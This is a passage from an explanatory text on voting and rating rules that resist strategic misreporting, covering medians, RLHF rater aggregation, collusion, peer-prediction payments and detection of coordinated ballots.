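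## Rules and procedures that limit steering

People who run elections, leaderboards and labelling projects can limit the effect of advice by changing how they collect or count ballots. A strategyproof rule would give the most thorough protection, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes almost every such rule for choosing a single winner, and a similar result now exists for rankings.

### What no ranking rule can do

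What counts as a gain for a voter is less obvious with rankings. Lederer uses the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. By this measure, a voter whose true ranking is ABC prefers BAC to CAB, because BAC differs from ABC on one pair and CAB differs on two. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can ever bring the result closer to her true ranking by misreporting it.

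Lederer adds two mild conditions, anonymity (the rule treats all voters alike) and unanimity (if every voter ranks one option above another, the result does too). No strategyproof rule meets both when there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Nearly every rule in use meets both conditions and therefore sometimes rewards a false ranking. Dropping either condition makes strategyproofness possible, but the obvious examples, which always output the same ranking or copy a particular voter, are useless.

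Lederer did most of the proof by computer. Two voters with five options can submit 14,400 combinations of ballots, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer wrote the three conditions as a logical formula with about 228,000 variables and used a program to show, in under a minute, that it cannot be satisfied. Larger cases follow from smaller ones. For instance, a suitable rule for ten voters could be turned into one for two voters by counting each ballot five times. A separate proof-checking program confirmed the whole argument.

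The theorem doesn't cover odd numbers of voters, and suitable rules exist for four options with three or five voters. This probably doesn't help in practice. With five or more options, no suitable rule exists for any odd number of voters from three up if the result must also follow any preference that all voters but one share. Common rules meet that condition once there are enough voters.

With only three options, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, is strategyproof. For the 23 voters in the earlier examples, it gives B, C, A, and none of them could get a ranking closer to her own by lying. This holds only if voters care about the whole ranking. If they care only about which option comes first, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies even with three options.

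With four options, a voter can gain by misreporting her ranking under the Kemeny rule, even if she cares about every pair. In Lederer's example, five voters rank the options ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The result is DABC, which contradicts the fourth voter on four of the six pairs. If she submits CBDA instead, the result is CDAB, which contradicts her true ranking on only three.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying, as the largest factor by which a lie can multiply the number of pairs of options on which the result agrees with her. Borda and other points rules have no limit, because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair may still be able to gain some agreement by lying. With ten options, the factor is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule but only 8 for the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders options by the worst place any voter gives them. The Minimal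 Compromise rule limits lying partly by making most ballots irrelevant. In a large electorate, every option is likely to be somebody's last choice, and the rule then leaves them all tied.

### Means and medians

Asking raters a simpler question, such as to score one answer from 0 to 10, helps more than changing the rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6, so the mean is 5. If the first rater reports 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median (the middle score) is 6 in both cases.

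The median depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so a rater who scores below the median can't pull it down by going lower. She can move it only by scoring above it, which would push it up. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, also argue for the median on democratic grounds, since with an odd number of raters it is the only score that no majority considers too high or too low.

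The median also resists some kinds of group advice. Suppose five raters honestly give 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 5.6, but the two lowest raters can both report 0 and bring it down to 4.4, which both prefer. They can't lower the median, which is 6. That would require someone at or above 6 to report a score below 6, which would leave that person worse off. For example, if an adviser gets the rater who thinks 7 to report 3, the median falls to 4.

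An adviser who wants a lower median has to pay, deceive or persuade at least one rater. A majority of raters who follow the adviser can still set the median to any value. For example, if three of five raters report 0, the median is 0 whatever the other two report.

The drawback of a median rule is that strong feelings, even honest ones, no longer count for more than weak ones. In the college-admissions example, information about grants has a mean value of +1.2 but a median of −1, so a median rule would leave it out too.

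The protection also disappears once scores become a ranking. Suppose three raters score two answers, X and Y, and the answer with the higher median ranks first:

| Answer | Other two raters | Third rater, honest | Median | Third rater, strategic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 and 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 and 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The third rater likes both answers but prefers Y, and she can put Y first by giving X a score of 0. Honesty was her best choice when she wanted X's score to be close to her own opinion of X, but she no longer wants that.

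Median estimates can also contradict each other when the questions are linked. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. The median estimates are 26 million workers and €106,000 of output per worker, which would make €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain each other in this way, a rule that accepts any consistent estimates, treats experts equally, is neutral between competing sets of estimates and always gives a consistent result must sometimes reward a false estimate.

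### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to their model of RLHF, in which each rater has her own weights for the features of an answer. Their method chooses a policy, meaning a way for the chatbot to behave, in five steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, to estimate her weights.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind her reports. More comparisons make the region smaller.
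3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Collect the medians from every possible pick.
4. Score each policy using whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, avoids policies that look good only because raters made too few comparisons to reveal their faults.

In the earlier example, one rater in ten pretended to care about rhyme. If the estimates are accurate, the median weight on rhyme stays at zero, so the pretence has no effect.

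The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and give a rater some reason to lie. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the most she can gain is roughly proportional to:

κ · √(d/n)

Here κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the chatbot might learn. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

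When raters are honest, the loss compared with the best policy for all *k* raters is at most roughly proportional to:

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

κ* is the same kind of measure for the best policy alone. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and the second from estimation errors. Doubling the number of raters cuts the first term by about 30% but doubles the second, unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons. That would require eight times as many labels in total. The first term also shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average as more raters join. In the grant example it never would.

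These guarantees need the strong assumption that the average features of the attainable policies fill a box, so that the chatbot can combine any amount of one feature with any amount of another. Real features often conflict. Suppose X and Y in the table above are brevity and detail, the scores are the three raters' weights, and the chatbot can't be both brief and detailed. It learns brevity if all the raters are honest, but the third rater can get detail by pretending not to care about brevity. Without the assumption, the welfare bound for strategyproof training applies again.

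Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, hold a separate vote on every choice the system will face. Only the side a rater takes counts, so she can't gain by exaggerating. They prove that this method and letting a randomly drawn rater make each choice are both strategyproof when people's preferences are weighted sums of features.

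Drawing raters at random also fails to account for how strongly people feel. If a small group cares a lot and a large majority leans slightly the other way, this method can lose almost all of the attainable value. In real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share, because such extreme conflicts didn't arise.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters always pick the option they prefer and the trained system faces the same choices as the raters did. This is consistent with the Borda result for reward models because the system here only ever chooses between two given options. A chatbot can write countless answers, so a rater can still help B by lying about A and C.

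### Deals between raters

All these guarantees concern one rater who changes her report while everybody else's stays the same. Raters who share an adviser can make deals. Suppose the pessimistic median has accurate estimates, and a chatbot can have any amount of humour and any amount of detail, each from −1 to 1:

| Rater | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Value at −1 for both | Value at 1 for both |
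|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Second | −1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

If all the raters are honest, both median weights are −1 and the chatbot gets as little humour and detail as possible. Neither of the first two raters can gain by being the only one to lie. But an adviser can tell them both to support both features. The medians then become positive, the chatbot gets as much humour and detail as possible, and each of the two raters' utility rises from −4 to 4. The same strategy works if the raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature.

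The deal is fragile, because the first rater would get 6 if she broke her promise to support detail while the second kept his promise to support humour. Secret reports make the deal harder to keep, since neither rater can check on the other. Here the deal raises the three raters' total value from −6 to 6 by restoring some of the influence of strong preferences that the median removed, but it would have lowered the total if the third rater had hated both features.

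### Paying for honest reports

Payments could offset what a rater gains by lying. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) schemes charge each participant for the loss that his report causes the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that uses VCG to combine several reward models. VCG can stop a single strategic participant who is willing to pay, but two who cooperate can both exaggerate so much that neither report alone changes the result, so neither pays. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments often impractical.

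Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so it can work when nobody knows the right answer. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. She is paid only if her report on the work matches another client's, and receives $1.54 if both report good work or $2.62 if both report bad work.

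If Alice was satisfied, she expects another client to be satisfied with 87% probability. An honest report then earns her 0.87 × $1.54, or about $1.34, while a lie earns $0.34. If she was dissatisfied, an honest report earns $1.60 and a lie $0.60. Honesty is worth a dollar more in both cases, provided that the other client is honest. But an adviser who can reach all the clients has something better to offer:

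| What every client does | Average payment each |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $1.40 |
| Always reports good work | $1.54 |
| Always reports bad work | $2.62 |

The payments give clients a reason to follow the adviser that they wouldn't otherwise have. Jurca and Faltings fix this by comparing each report with at least four others and paying the most when all but one of them match. Even good plumbers have the occasional unhappy client, so honest reports fit this pattern better than identical ones. The method doesn't work if all the clients collude and can share the money. A one-dollar advantage also won't deter someone who would gain more than that from the plumber's bad reputation.

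Most such schemes ensure only that honesty earns the highest score on average, which may not be enough if raters get a bonus for passing a threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme naturally makes honesty the best strategy under every payment rule that rises with the score, and designed one that does for yes-or-no reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy in a large enough pool, even if its members start with different beliefs.

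People may not respond to peer-prediction payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for these payments.

A simpler scheme hides questions with known answers among the others. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people each compared nine pairs of chatbot answers and earned a bonus if they got two hidden test questions right. For each of those two, a reward model gave the right answer a probability above 99.99%. This is a good way to catch inattentive raters, but it would hardly affect somebody following strategic advice, who could answer the obvious questions honestly and lie about the contested ones. Contested questions make poor tests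 because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, raters may legitimately prefer different answers.

### Weights, secrecy and safer questions

Organisers can also give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan that identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts everybody's weight to encourage honesty. Raters then lose their anonymity, and organisers need a reliable measure of accuracy. If organisers measure accuracy by agreement with the final verdicts, a large enough group of followers will look accurate, as in the Community Notes simulation. A patient adviser could also tell followers to be honest on most items and lie only about one topic.

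Hiding the other ballots makes it harder for voters to work out which false ranking would help them. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, the informed voters buried a rival much less often when they couldn't see the other ballots. Conitzer and colleagues say that hiding the ballots or the voting rule may help, but that organisers often can't guarantee this secrecy. Secrecy probably stops individual voters better than it stops an adviser, who can take polls or ask followers how they intend to vote. Hiding the rule has a larger drawback, since nobody outside can then check the count.

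An organiser can give voters less opportunity to lie by choosing which questions to ask. In *Lie on the Fly* (2019), Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues study a Borda election in which the organiser asks one voter at a time to compare two candidates and stops when the winner is certain. Voters know which candidates can still win, and lie only when doing so might help them and can't hurt them. Such voters never lie about two candidates who can both still win, so a careful organiser asks about those pairs whenever possible.

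In simulations with real rankings of sushi, T-shirts and courses, voters lied in only 0.3% to 0.5% of answers on average. Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a big threat. But when the organiser chose questions at random, the lies changed the winner in 9% to 16% of elections, depending on the data. Choosing questions more carefully reduced this effect. Lies can also make the process longer, although the increase wasn't statistically significant for the most efficient way of choosing questions. The simulated voters acted alone and cautiously, so an adviser who had pooled their answers might find lies that the voters would miss.

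### Random assignment and identity checks

An adviser with a small following can control particular items if followers choose what to rate. Suppose three people rate each answer, the majority decides, and 10% of raters follow the adviser. By putting two followers on each targeted answer, the adviser can decide 15% of all answers, including the ones that matter most to them. If the organiser assigns raters at random, followers will form a majority on only about 2.8% of answers, and the adviser can't choose which.

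Random assignment takes little effort, but it doesn't protect against a general instruction such as "prefer the shorter answer". When a reward model learns from all the comparisons together, raters who follow the instruction still supply 10% of the labels, whichever comparisons they are assigned.

Organisers can also separate people who might help each other. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) covers systems in which participants judge one another, as in peer review. If reviewers judge only people outside their own group, two members of the same group can't trade favours, but members of different groups still can. The survey concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible.

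Identity checks stop one person from voting through many accounts, but they somewhat reduce privacy and participation. Like Arena's logins, they do little against an adviser whose followers are all real people with one account each.

### Ballots that look too similar

Organisers might instead search for groups of suspiciously similar ballots. This works best with long ballots. Two voters ranking ten candidates at random would submit the same ranking only about once in 3.6 million times, whereas two people comparing a single pair of answers will often agree. But supporters of a party may submit identical rankings because they copied its how-to-vote card or because they share its opinions, and the ballots alone can't show which.

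Even with a fairly accurate test for raters who follow an adviser, most of the people flagged could be honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters follow an adviser, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest raters. It will flag 18 followers and 49 honest raters. An adviser can reduce the number of followers caught by giving them slightly different ballots. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* lists detecting collusion among the problems researchers still know little about.

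People can also agree because they make the same honest mistake. Many might say that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil without anybody having told them to. The surprisingly popular method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to correct such mistakes. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method selects the answer that is more common than predicted. If most people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether São Paulo is the capital, and expect nearly everyone to agree, "no" will be more common than predicted and will be selected.

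In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) tested versions of SP voting with 432 people, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. These versions recovered the true rankings better than Borda and other standard rules, but required people to answer a second question each time.

However, the surprisingly popular method could make secret advice more effective. Suppose 30 of 100 people would choose an answer, and everyone predicts 30. If five others secretly agree to choose it too, it gets more votes than predicted and wins with 35. The method is designed to correct honest errors about facts, and a hidden campaign produces the same pattern as a well-informed minority.

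An organiser can avoid judging motives by limiting what any group of similar ballots can achieve, as the Hugo nomination rule does.
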